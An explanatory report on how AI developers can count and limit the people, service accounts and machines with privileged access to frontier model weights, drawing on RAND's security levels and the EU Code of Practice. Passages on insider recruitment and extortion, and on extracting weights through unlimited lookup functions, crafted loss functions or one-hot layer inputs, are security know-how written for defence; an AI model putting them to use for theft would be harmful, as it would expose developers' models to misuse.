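# Measuring who holds privileged access to frontier model weights

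## Model weights, privileged access and key risk indicators

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a full copy of them can run the model without its developer. A company that keeps its weights private still has to give some people, programs and machines access to them to train, test and run the model. Security teams can count how many of each have access and track the numbers over time. These concepts come from ordinary information security, although model weights are an unusual asset to apply them to.

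### What the weights are and what a thief needs

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge.

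Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, reports in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the starting point for much later work, that these files take up terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time). For example, a hypothetical model with one trillion weights of two bytes each would take up two terabytes. Its files would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in about four and a half hours. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because large copies are easier to notice and block. By contrast, the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

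Nearly all the expense of developing a frontier model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts frontier training at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. A thief avoids these costs but, according to RAND, still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can get computing power elsewhere, and in 2024 RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the weights do not always reveal the whole architecture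 and that the thief also needs some skill in machine learning. He considered both obstacles minor compared with the cost of producing the weights. The common claim that a thief needs only computing power is therefore slightly simplified but fair.

A developer can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but it cannot take back a stolen copy of model weights because it does not control files on someone else's disk.

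### Using a model and holding its weights

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back while the weights stay on the company's machines. The company sees the traffic and can refuse requests or close accounts. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had misused its Claude models, and that it could spot the misuse partly because it runs the models itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a closed model to a helper whose dealings with you are controlled by a company, and an open model to a helper you take home.

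Once someone steals a model's weights, monitoring the API no longer matters, as Nevo pointed out, and whoever holds the weights can remove the model's trained-in refusals with some further training. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a thief could distribute the modified model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to published ones, but notes that stolen weights may have none of the mitigations that a developer builds in before a deliberate release.

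The API does not fully protect a model. RAND's list of attacks includes model extraction, in which an attacker works out weights from the model's answers, and distillation, in which an attacker trains an imitation on those answers. But a count of weight access leaves out API customers because they have no permissions on the weight files.

The same distinction applies to the developer's own staff. A researcher who types prompts into an internal tool is a user, while a colleague who can open the weight files holds the weights, even if they never open them. RAND observes that most work with weights does not need free read access to the full files and could instead use software that answers queries without letting anyone copy the weights.

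### Principals, entitlements and least privilege

A principal is anything to which an administrator can grant access: a person's account, a service account (an account that software uses) or the identity of an AI agent. An entitlement is one permission that one principal holds on one resource. Least privilege is the rule that each principal should hold only the entitlements its work requires. RAND places least privilege in the lowest of its five security levels, among the measures a company needs to stop even amateurs.

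In a block of forty flats with one tenant each, every tenant's key opens the front door and one flat, so the tenants are forty principals with eighty entitlements between them. The caretaker has a master key that opens every flat. The managing agent has no key to any flat but can tell a locksmith to cut one. Both have privileged access, because the caretaker can enter any flat and the agent can change who gets in. Under least privilege, the caretaker would carry only the keys to the stairwell and the boiler room, and the master key would be kept in a sealed box for emergencies such as burst pipes.

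For weights, privileged access is any access beyond ordinary use of the model that lets a principal read or copy the weights or change their protections. An invented AI company might have these five principals:

| Principal | Entitlement | Privileged access to the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy analyst's account | Send prompts to the model | No |
| Service account for a test suite | Send prompts and record the answers | No |
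| Training engineer's account | Read the weight files | Yes, can copy them |
| Service account for nightly backups | Read everything in storage | Yes, can copy them |
| Identity administrator's account | Edit the list of who may read the files | Yes, can change their protection |

People often overlook the administrator, who cannot open any weight files now but could within hours. The backup account violates least privilege if its access to "everything in storage" includes files that another system already backs up. The number of principals can differ from the number of entitlements. If the training engineer can read three versions of the model, he is one principal with three entitlements.

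### Indicators, controls and incident counts

A key risk indicator is a measure that an organisation tracks over time against thresholds, because a rise in it signals growing risk before any loss occurs. The number of principals with privileged access to the weights can serve as one.

A key risk indicator, such as the number of accounts that can read a model's weights, gives managers a reason to act but does not itself limit access. Access is limited by controls, which are rules or mechanisms such as a requirement that two people approve any copying of the weights. An incident count tallies thefts, leaks or breaches that have already happened. Suppose that at a company with the two-person rule, 20 accounts can read the weights in January and 60 in December. The indicator has tripled, although the control has not changed and the incident count has stayed at zero.

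Incident counts are an especially poor risk indicator for model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. These findings are consistent if a leak doesn't count as a theft, but either way the total is tiny. RAND also warns that intrusions by the most capable attackers mostly go undiscovered for years, and several national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public. A developer that has recorded no thefts may therefore have missed one.

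Developers' published policies seldom include a number to watch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded such policies partly on whether each threshold on a key risk indicator had a matching quantitative threshold for containment, the measures that keep a model from getting out. One developer scored 0% on this test. It promised "strong access controls" and strong authentication around its training environments, code and parameters, but gave no quantity that would let an outsider tell strong from weak. The assessment's risk indicators for that developer concern what the model can do, and it would class a count of weight holders as a key control indicator, which measures how well the protections hold. In practice, it matters that someone tracks the number and has decided in advance which values call for action.

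### Why each holder adds risk

The argument for counting the people who hold access is that an attacker can bribe, coerce or impersonate any of them, and any of them can make a mistake. Each additional person is another chance for one of these things to happen.

RAND's catalogue of attack methods includes ways to recruit or extort an employee that demand little of the attacker. A recruiter can pose as anyone and fit his story to the target, for example by offering an employee who thinks AI should advance more slowly a plan that would supposedly slow it. An extortionist can persuade an employee to copy one harmless-looking file as a favour, then explain that this was a serious offence and threaten to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating. A patient state can also train people before they apply and help them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. Vetting can miss spies, as it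 did with Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade.

An attacker can impersonate someone with privileged access even if that person is loyal. Computer systems treat anyone with the holder's credentials as the holder, so RAND expects measures against insiders to work against masqueraders too. Carelessness often makes impersonation possible. The breach of the password manager LastPass began when an attacker exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier.

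In RAND's 32 interviews, experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats insiders as a threat to the models that companies run only internally, which it calls high-value targets for theft. A recent criminal case has made the concern more concrete. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October 2026 American agents arrested a man who was then an OpenAI engineer, and that prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, not weights. The article also cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said internal access was so wide that anyone who could open the company's code could see the technical details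 of many projects. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and states.

A count of people with privileged access treats a careful engineer with a locked-down laptop the same as a contractor who reuses passwords, though the engineer adds less risk. Many attacks also bypass these people. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine groups, including tampered hardware and armed break-ins. Such attacks make the count a weaker measure of total risk, but not of the part that grows with every grant of access. In Nevo's calculation, a leak is more likely than not with 50 highly trusted employees.

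### RAND's advice and what came after

Two of the eight urgent priorities in RAND's 2024 report are directly relevant to counting who has privileged access. RAND recommends that developers centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems and reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. It thought most of the eight priorities were feasible within about a year, and said that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively implemented them.

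RAND places centralising copies of the weights at its second security level, which aims to stop most opportunistic professional attackers, and calls it a prerequisite for many other controls. It places reducing the number of people with access at the third level, which is meant to counter criminal syndicates and insiders. The order matters because a company that does not know where its copies are cannot say who can reach them. Restricting access to the main store gives little assurance if an old copy sits on an open file server.

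RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The answer depends largely on whether researchers need the files themselves to do their work. If they can run their experiments through a restricted interface, as RAND suggests they often could, a company can remove people's access with much less loss of productivity. If the interface hinders their work, the case against such a large reduction is stronger.

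RAND has not withdrawn the advice. Its June 2024 revision added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and made one addition to the appendix on attack methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the know-how behind AI models and states that its levels build on the weight levels without replacing them. It also explains that a count suits weights because a company can gather them on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and memory, and no permission list covers it.

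Other work focuses on Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it and identifies personnel security as one of the needs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, are developing a standard for that level that covers insiders as well as cyber, physical and supply chain security. Both efforts build on RAND's blueprint.

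### What a count has to specify

Suppose a company announces that 40 people have access to its weights. A reader can do very little with that figure before getting answers to five questions:

- Access to which copy? The company may mean the finished model only, or it may include checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), backups and the copy in a running machine's memory.
- What kind of access? Reading the files, copying them elsewhere and changing their protections are separate powers, and a principal may have one without the others.
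- Access by whom? Forty people may sit alongside several hundred service accounts and AI agents that can read the same files.
- For how long? An engineer whose permission stays in force until someone removes it differs from one who can request two hours of access and then loses it.
- By which path? Some principals appear by name on the permission list for the weights. Others get there through a group, an administrator's role or control of a machine that has the weights loaded.

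## Which copies and which kinds of access to count

By the time a model reaches customers, its developer may hold dozens of copies besides the file that holds the finished model, and different teams control them. Counting the names on that file's permission list is the quickest way to get a figure like "40 people", but the figure is correct only for that file.

### Where copies arise

During training, the weights sit in the memory of many machines, and a crash would wipe them out. The training program therefore saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage every few hours. Engineers later delete most checkpoints but keep some for research, or in case they need to return to an earlier point in training. A checkpoint from the end of the main training run is nearly as capable as the finished model but usually has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief might prefer it.

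The developer then makes new files from the result of that run. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, produces a full new set of weights each time, unless the engineers save only the changes. A file of changes is useless without the original, so it doesn't count as a copy. Compression stores each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Researchers copy the weights to their own servers, and operations teams place replicas in several regions near customers. Every group of machines that runs the model also holds a copy in memory, though these machines need to be counted separately.

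RAND lists five environments where weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public API, and on-premises deployment. In on-premises deployment, another organisation runs the model, and its administrators can reach the weights too. The five make a good first checklist, although backups can come from any of them.

An invented company's inventory of stored copies might look like this:

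| Copy | Number | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints kept from training | 12 | Training team |
| Final file | 1 | Training team |
| Fine-tuned versions | 3 | Product team |
| Compressed version | 1 | Product team |
| Research copies | 4 | Individual researchers |
| Regional replicas | 5 | Operations team |
| Backups of the first four rows, two of each file | 34 | IT department |
| Total | 60 | |

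The permission list on the final file covers one copy out of 60. Adding every list that the training and product teams maintain still leaves 43 copies uncovered. Most of those are backups, because the backup system automatically copies everything in main storage.

Copies accumulate because storage is cheap. Storing two terabytes costs roughly $50 a month at ordinary cloud prices, a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining the model, so engineers have good reason to keep extra copies.

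### Why counts miss backups

A backup is a copy that a company keeps for recovery, and a snapshot is a storage system's record of everything on a disk at one moment. Companies usually automate both.

In many companies an IT team runs the backup system for everyone, and its members may not know that the files include model weights. They can still restore any file to a location they choose and read it there, even if they are not on the permission list for the weights.

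A backup can also preserve old permissions. Suppose an engineer leaves the training team in March and an administrator removes her from the access list on the main store. The February snapshot may still carry the old list, and if it does, she can open the weights if she can reach the snapshot. If someone restores the whole folder from that snapshot in June, her old permission may return too.

Companies keep some backups for years, partly to satisfy auditors. Some companies lock these backups so that nobody can delete them early, because ransomware gangs try to destroy backups before they demand money. A developer can therefore retire a model, delete every working copy and still hold the weights long afterwards.

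RAND's security levels have no separate rule for backups of weights. These backups fall under its general storage rules, which apply to every copy. The backup tools RAND lists at the lowest level are meant to help IT staff remove compromised devices and accounts.

### Decryption keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone who can get both an encrypted backup of the weights and its key therefore holds the weights, but someone who can get only one of the two does not.

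Suppose 30 people at a company can download the encrypted backups of a model's weights, 12 can use the decryption key, and nine can do both. Those nine can get the decrypted weights. If three others among the 30 can't currently use the key but administer the key system, they can give themselves permission, so a careful count includes them and comes to 12.

The count goes back up to 30 if, as is common, the storage service keeps the key and decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it. This protects the company if someone steals a disk from the data centre, but it does not reduce the number of employees who can read the weights. A company that reports its backups as "encrypted" may mean only this kind of encryption.

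RAND's rules on keys get stricter at higher security levels. At the lowest level, RAND accepts 128-bit encryption on a best-effort basis. At the second, it calls for 256-bit encryption, a login before anyone can use a key, and key management software that stores all keys and releases them only to approved users. At the third, the devices that store the keys cannot share a machine with less secure work. At the fifth, RAND rules out any recovery route, so a company that loses a key loses the data permanently. Most companies would find that hard to accept for a backup, since the point of a backup is recovery. But every recovery route adds people who can obtain the key, and the count should include them.

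A company can also use encryption keys to deal with backups that have long retention periods. If it encrypts one model's backups under a key that it uses for nothing else, it can destroy that key and make all of them unreadable at once, including the locked ones. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets them by signing a code that independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary and was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The chairs who led the drafting of that chapter assumed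 it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The appendix on security, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers "unreleased model parameters", parameters being another word for weights. Its main measures on copies and access commit signatories to:

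- keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations that store the weights
- manage access on all of those devices, with alerts if someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate, and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that guards them
- decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep its contents
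- authorise only the software and people that need access, and check this at least every six months
- limit the number of people who reach the weights through an interface without hardening, meaning protection against copying and other misuse.

The chapter sets no maximum number of copies or people. It restrains copying through access controls and alerts. The six-month review interval applies to the authorisations, and the register has no review interval of its own. The register lists places, so a company still has to look up who can access each one.

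The appendix does not mention backups, but its first objective is accountability over "all copies of stored model parameters", which includes them. The glossary's definition of a model also includes versions fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with different safety measures. The glossary does not define "unreleased". The term most naturally covers weights the developer has not published, even if customers already use the model through an API, because signatories must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. A signatory would therefore still have to protect a retired model's weights if a forgotten backup remained. The main exemption is for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

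According to the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change to the EU's AI Office. They must also explain how far their protections align with relevant guidance, and the chapter gives RAND's 2024 report as an example. The British government's code on AI cyber security is much less specific. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), it calls for a comprehensive inventory of assets and proportionate protection for confidential weights.

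A register can miss copies on a company's network that nobody recorded, for instance because a researcher moved the weights to a separate server. RAND's second security level therefore requires the company either to prevent staff from making copies that break its storage rules or to search the network regularly for such copies. Those rules allow weights only on servers, not laptops, and forbid copying them so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system".

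A developer needs the search as well as the register, because people forget to register copies. Unregistered copies can be hard to find. A search for exact duplicates will miss fine-tuned and compressed versions, developers usually split weights into many smaller files, and an encrypted backup of a model looks like any other encrypted backup. If each search turns up a few unregistered copies, the count of people with access is probably too low as well.

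At RAND's third level, much of this is unnecessary because employees can no longer make another copy on their own. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy in advance.

### A scale of access

The developer can then record what each principal can do with each copy in the inventory. The table lists these powers from most to least dangerous.

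| Access | What the principal can do | What a thief gains from the account |
|---|---|---|
| Changing permissions | Edit the access list, the rules for keys or the code that guards the weights | Any of the powers below, perhaps after a short delay |
| Making copies | Place the full weights in new locations | The weights, and a new location for others to attack |
| Direct reading | Open the files or load them into any program | The weights, as fast as the network can carry them |
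| Running arbitrary code with limited output | Run any program on the weights but take out only a set amount of data | A portion of the weights that grows with time |
| Using a restricted interface | Call a few functions that the security team has reviewed | The results of those calls |
| Plain inference | Send text and receive text | The model's answers |

The first three rows count as privileged access. Plain inference is ordinary use, and RAND estimated that a limit of even 100 tokens per second on one set of credentials would probably force a thief to spend months extracting a model this way. The two rows in between are harder to classify. A researcher who can run any code but take out only a little data can copy the weights in principle, and the size of the limit determines whether they could do so in practice. It makes sense to report these researchers separately, along with their limits.

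Direct reading and copying are almost the same power on an ordinary computer system, since anyone who can read a file can save it somewhere else. RAND treats them that way, and from its third level upwards it would deny even authorised users direct read access because reading "enables trivial copying". The two powers differ when something else stops the data from leaving, such as a room with no network connection.

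The ability to change permissions belongs at the top of the scale, because an engineer who can rewrite a restricted interface on her own authority can make it unrestricted. The European Commission's text supports this placement by committing signatories to background checks on staff who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access. RAND likewise counts any change to security-relevant code or configuration as a sensitive interaction, on a par with direct access to the weights.

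A principal often has several of these powers over several copies. The simplest approach is to count each principal once, at the highest level it has on any copy. A researcher who uses a restricted interface in production but can read an old checkpoint directly counts as a direct reader.

### RAND's three interface designs

RAND's third security level offers three ways to let people work with weights without giving them a copy. A company can use different designs for different teams, and RAND expects security teams to reject or add to its suggestions.

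In the first design, people reach the weights only through functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers send and receive text. Researchers who fine-tune the model get two more functions. The first runs the model forwards, taking numbers that represent an input and returning the final layer's results. The second runs it backwards, taking gradients (numbers that show how the output should change) for the final layer and returning the matching gradients for the input. These functions are enough for a good deal of training research. Each result reveals a little about the weights without containing them.

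The security team also has to look for functions that return only part of the weights. RAND's example is a function that takes a position number and returns the one weight stored there. Each call returns perhaps two bytes, but an engineer can write a short loop that calls the function for every position. At a million calls per second, the loop would copy a model with a trillion weights in under 12 days. Anyone who can use that function without a limit has full access to the weights, and the count should list them as direct readers.

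A less obvious case is a function that takes a researcher's own loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training) and returns the score. Researchers have a legitimate need for this, but if the formula can refer to the weights, an engineer can write one that returns the value of the first weight, then use the same loop to read the rest.

In the second design, authorised users can run any code on the weights, inside a secure environment that restricts how much data comes out. A server might have one channel that only accepts uploads and another that returns results at a very low data rate. This suits exploratory research, where nobody can predict which functions a researcher will need. Since the code is unrestricted, the security of the weights depends entirely on the output limit.

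The third design puts no software limits on how engineers use the weights, but they must work on a computer or network with no outside connection, in a room that electronic devices may not enter or leave. Engineers can still carry out what they memorize or write on paper, which is very little compared with a terabyte. RAND finds this design promising for the most flexible work, but notes that it costs more, scales badly and gets harder to enforce as electronics shrink.

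In 2024 RAND observed that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, gave users the full weights and so satisfied none of the three. A developer that used such tools would have to list those users as direct readers, even if its policies classified them differently.

### Output quotas and the number of accounts

For the second design, RAND suggests keeping total output across all users below about 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. It also describes a more convenient scheme in which each approved researcher can take out 1 GB a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, "for example 50". For a one-terabyte model, this scheme would allow far more output than the suggested limit. Fifty accounts could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of the model and 60 times the limit. Even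 one account could exceed the limit by taking out 12 GB a year.

The table shows how quickly accounts with this quota could copy out a one-terabyte model. The last column is for a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, assuming the original uses 16.

| Accounts | Output per year | Time to take out 1 TB | Time to take out the 4-bit version (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 GB | 83 years | 21 years |
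| 10 | 120 GB | 8 years | 2 years |
| 50 | 600 GB | 20 months | 5 months |
| 100 | 1,200 GB | 10 months | 11 weeks |

RAND defends the quota by arguing that a theft would take too long to be feasible or useful. That is convincing for one dishonest researcher, who would need decades, but much less so for an attacker who controls many accounts at once, perhaps by breaking into the system that issues the quotas. Each account adds the same amount to the possible leak, so doubling the number of approved researchers halves the time needed by a thief who controls all their accounts. The bottom row is realistic, since RAND elsewhere allows up to 100 people this kind of access.

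To stay within the 1% limit with 50 accounts, the company would have to cut each quota to about 17 MB a month. Alternatively, everyone could share one slow channel. RAND's sample server returns at most 400 KB an hour, or about 3.5 GB a year, well within the limit. (RAND equates this with about 100 bits per second but probably meant bytes, since 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes per second.) Fifty researchers might find such a channel too slow for their work.

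The 4-bit column matters because a thief does not need the weights at full precision. RAND notes that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, and it advises developers to base their limits on that size even if their own model uses more bits. RAND also thought that even 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only some sections of the network handle each piece of text. A quarter of the 4-bit version is about 63 GB, which 50 accounts could take out in under six weeks.

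RAND expects thieves to find more ways to shrink the weights, so it recommends treating them as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. The one-terabyte model then counts as 100 GB, and 1% of that is 1 GB a year for all users together. The quota scheme gives a single researcher that much every month. Limiting output also depends on models staying large. If a 20 GB model became dangerous enough to protect, 50 accounts could extract it in 12 days, and RAND accepts that output limits may then become unworkable.

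The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would badly hamper researchers without stopping thieves. The arithmetic suggests both sides have a point, because a limit loose enough for 50 people to work comfortably can also let a thief take a compressed model within months.

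At its fourth level, RAND limits everything that leaves the protected environment, including the model's answers to customers, and enforces the limit in hardware, for example with low-bandwidth cables. It suggests a total of 5% of the weights per year but says the figure needs more research. At the fifth level, one of its two storage options is a completely isolated network from which at most 50 GB may leave each month. That is 600 GB a year, the same as the 50 researchers' quotas, but here several people must review and approve each removal, and the storage devices used can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

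## Counting the people with direct access

Once a security team has an inventory of the weight copies and a scale of access, it can start counting people, which requires combining records from three systems. The storage system holds the permission lists for the files, the cloud provider's console holds roles that may cover everything in the company's account, and the identity system, which manages logins, holds group memberships. The total changes at almost every step as the team combines them.

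### From permission lists to people

The table follows an invented company through the count.

| Step | What the team finds | Running count |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the grants | 11 accounts, 3 groups and 1 outside company | 15 entries |
| Expand the groups | 94 accounts inside the groups, besides the 11 | 105 listings |
| Remove repeats | 12 accounts that appear twice | 93 accounts |
| Set aside service accounts | 8 accounts that software uses | 85 accounts |
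| Merge accounts into people | 2 shared accounts to set aside, and 10 people with two accounts each | 73 people |
| Resolve the shared accounts | 7 users not yet counted | 80 people |
| Add people the lists omit | 6 contractors, 2 executives and 4 storage administrators | 92 people |

The team first exports every grant on every copy in the inventory, and on the interfaces through which people run code on the weights. It should export them all on the same day, because an engineer who changes teams between two exports may appear twice or not at all. Cloud roles are the easiest grants to miss. A role that lets its holder read all the storage in the company's cloud account covers the weights without naming them, so searching the grants for the names of the weight files will not find it.

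A group is a named set of accounts that lets an administrator give a permission to all of them together, and one group can contain another. At the invented company, the training group has 24 accounts of its own and also contains the evaluation group, which has 13. Someone who adds a new colleague to the evaluation group therefore gives them access to the weights, perhaps without knowing it. The team has to replace each group with its members until only accounts remain, and keep track of the groups it has already replaced in case two contain each other. It should also look for rules that deny access, since in most systems a denial overrides a grant.

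An engineer with administrative duties often has an everyday account and a more powerful one, but counts as one person. The team can match accounts to people using the staff numbers in personnel records, which are more reliable than names. An account that matches nobody may belong to someone who has left, and the cautious choice is to count it as a person until someone finds the owner.

Personnel records can be wrong about who is using a company's computers. *AI Security Priorities* reports that North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some ran "laptop farms", where company laptops sit in one place while people elsewhere control them. One entry in the count could therefore represent several people.

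RAND prohibits shared accounts even at its lowest security level, so a company that meets that level has none to check. Any other company should count everyone who knows a shared account's password or can look it up. The access log is not enough if it records only which account opened the weights. At the invented company, 14 people share a login for night-time emergencies and another six share one on a laboratory workstation. The team had already counted 13 of these 20 people, which leaves seven to add.

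The count misses the remaining 12 people for several reasons. The contractors sign in through their own employer's system, so the permission list shows the employer as a single entry. The two executives know the login for the owner account, which the founders created when they signed up with the cloud provider and which overrides every permission list. The storage administrators can reach the weights because they run the system that holds the files, so their access doesn't appear in the permissions on the weights. Staff of the cloud provider may have similar access, but they belong with the count of machines. People who could gain access indirectly, for example by resetting a colleague's password, need a separate analysis.

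This takes less work for a company that already follows RAND's second security level, because its security team tracks which individuals, devices, services, roles and processes can access which resources.

### Three truthful totals

The team can then sort the 92 people by the most powerful access each has to any copy of the weights. At the invented company, the 26 direct readers work on an isolated network and cannot take a copy away, so the table lists them separately from the people who can.

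| Most powerful access | People at this level | People at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Changing permissions | 12 | 12 |
| Making copies | 16 | 28 |
| Direct reading, on an isolated network | 26 | 54 |
| Running any code, with limited output | 38 | 92 |

The company can truthfully report that 28 people can copy its weights, that 54 can read them, or that 92 can run their own code on them. It could lower the largest figure to 86 by counting only its own employees. A journalist who compared this company's 28 with a competitor's 92 might conclude that the competitor was careless, even though the two companies could have identical arrangements.

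A company can prevent the confusion by publishing the whole table. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends something close to this, with developers giving approximate counts of employees and contractors at each tier of access. There would be separate tiers for prompting a model, fine-tuning it and reaching its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Developers would also count the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters, which testers need in order to see what a model could do without its refusals. Those people may never touch a weight file, but a dishonest one could misuse the model immediately, so they need a separate count.

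### How many people should have access

For its third security level, RAND sets a limit for each kind of access:

- 100 people may run any code on the weights with limited output.
- 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

RAND does not derive these numbers from a calculation, and it describes its security levels as a guide for security teams, not a standard to comply with. It also does not say whether the groups may overlap. If the 20 copiers are among the 50 and the 50 are among the 100, at most 100 people have access. If the groups are separate, the total could reach 170.

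The invented company has 38 people with limited output, 26 on the isolated network and 16 who can make copies, all within the limits. But the 12 people who can change permissions could give themselves the power to copy. If the company counts them, it has 28 potential copiers and exceeds the limit of 20. Counting them is the safer interpretation, because an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could also use it to gain the power to copy.

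The limits stay the same as a company grows, so a growing developer has to refuse access to a larger share of its staff each year. A hundred people are a tenth of a company with 1,000 employees and a fiftieth of one with 5,000. RAND also recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to the weights, which means 184 screenings a year for the invented company. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the commercial background checks that most technology companies use are not good enough to catch recruits of foreign states, so the company would need better screening.

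RAND's second level is far more permissive. It restricts access to relevant employees, but these include "the full relevant development team". A company where 400 people develop the model could give all 400 access and still meet the second level. They would have to connect through the internal network and confirm their identity with a hardware security key, and the company would record what they did. RAND accepts this number because the second level is not designed to stop insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. To move up to the third level, the company would have to take flexible access away from at least 230 of the 400, even on the reading that allows 170.

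### The dispute over the low tens

The 32 experts who disagreed about whether to cut the group to the low tens included 14 who worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them senior security staff. RAND does not say which experts took which side.

The objections that the cut is unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified are three different claims, and a company could accept one and reject the others. Someone who thinks the cut is unnecessary presumably believes that monitoring and other controls already contain the danger from insiders. Someone who thinks it is infeasible believes that the company could not build models with so few people holding the weights. An expert who calls it unjustified may agree that it would work and would reduce the risk, but think the reduction is not worth the lost research.

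The restricted interfaces that RAND proposes to get around the dispute are a good answer to the claim that the cut is infeasible, since people can keep working after they lose direct access. They also make the cut less disruptive, although someone has to build them and researchers have to put up with them. People who think the insider risk is already under control would have no reason to change their minds, because they would need evidence about how often insiders steal weights, and there is hardly any.

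The limits also vary with what each interface allows. The limit of 20 people who can make copies is close to what the strictest experts wanted for everyone, so in effect RAND applies the low tens only to people who could take the model. The limit of 100 for access with limited output leaves room for a sizeable research team. The limit of 50 on the isolated network is a compromise, and it is reassuring only if the isolation works, because by Nevo's calculation a leak is more likely than not with 50 trusted employees.

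### The research case for wider access

Some people who ask for access to the weights want to make the model safer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm, and several of the methods it describes require access to the model's internals. For example, a probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) to detect signs of misuse. Probes are fast, take little compute, and are easy to retrain. Other methods edit the weights to suppress dangerous knowledge, or search the activations for patterns that cause bad behaviour so that further training can correct it. A company that let only a dozen people work on its model's internals would do less of this research.

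Most of these researchers need the activations more than the files, but an interface that returned activations without sharing the files would be hard to make safe. Most layers mainly multiply their input by a table of weights. A researcher who can choose the input to such a layer and read its output can send in a one followed by zeros to get the first column of the table, then move the one along to get the other columns. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, about 10,000 calls would copy the whole table.

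The alternative is to let researchers run any code they like and limit what comes out, but activations are bulky. If each layer passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, one token produces 20 KB per layer. A researcher with RAND's suggested quota of 1 GB a month could then take out one layer's activations for 50,000 tokens (about 37,500 words), while some methods for studying a model's inner workings use billions of tokens. The researcher can instead train a probe inside the secure environment and take out only the finished probe, which in its simplest form has one weight per input and would occupy 20 KB.

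A company can therefore give many people what they need for probes without giving them the weights. Open-ended work is harder to accommodate, because an engineer tracking down a fault does not know in advance what she will need to look at, and popular debugging tools are built to load the full model. Shah and colleagues favour hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model runs, but acknowledge that using it during training makes models harder to train and debug. RAND expects some kinds of interpretability research (the study of how a model works inside) to require direct access even at its highest security level, and would move that research to a completely isolated network.

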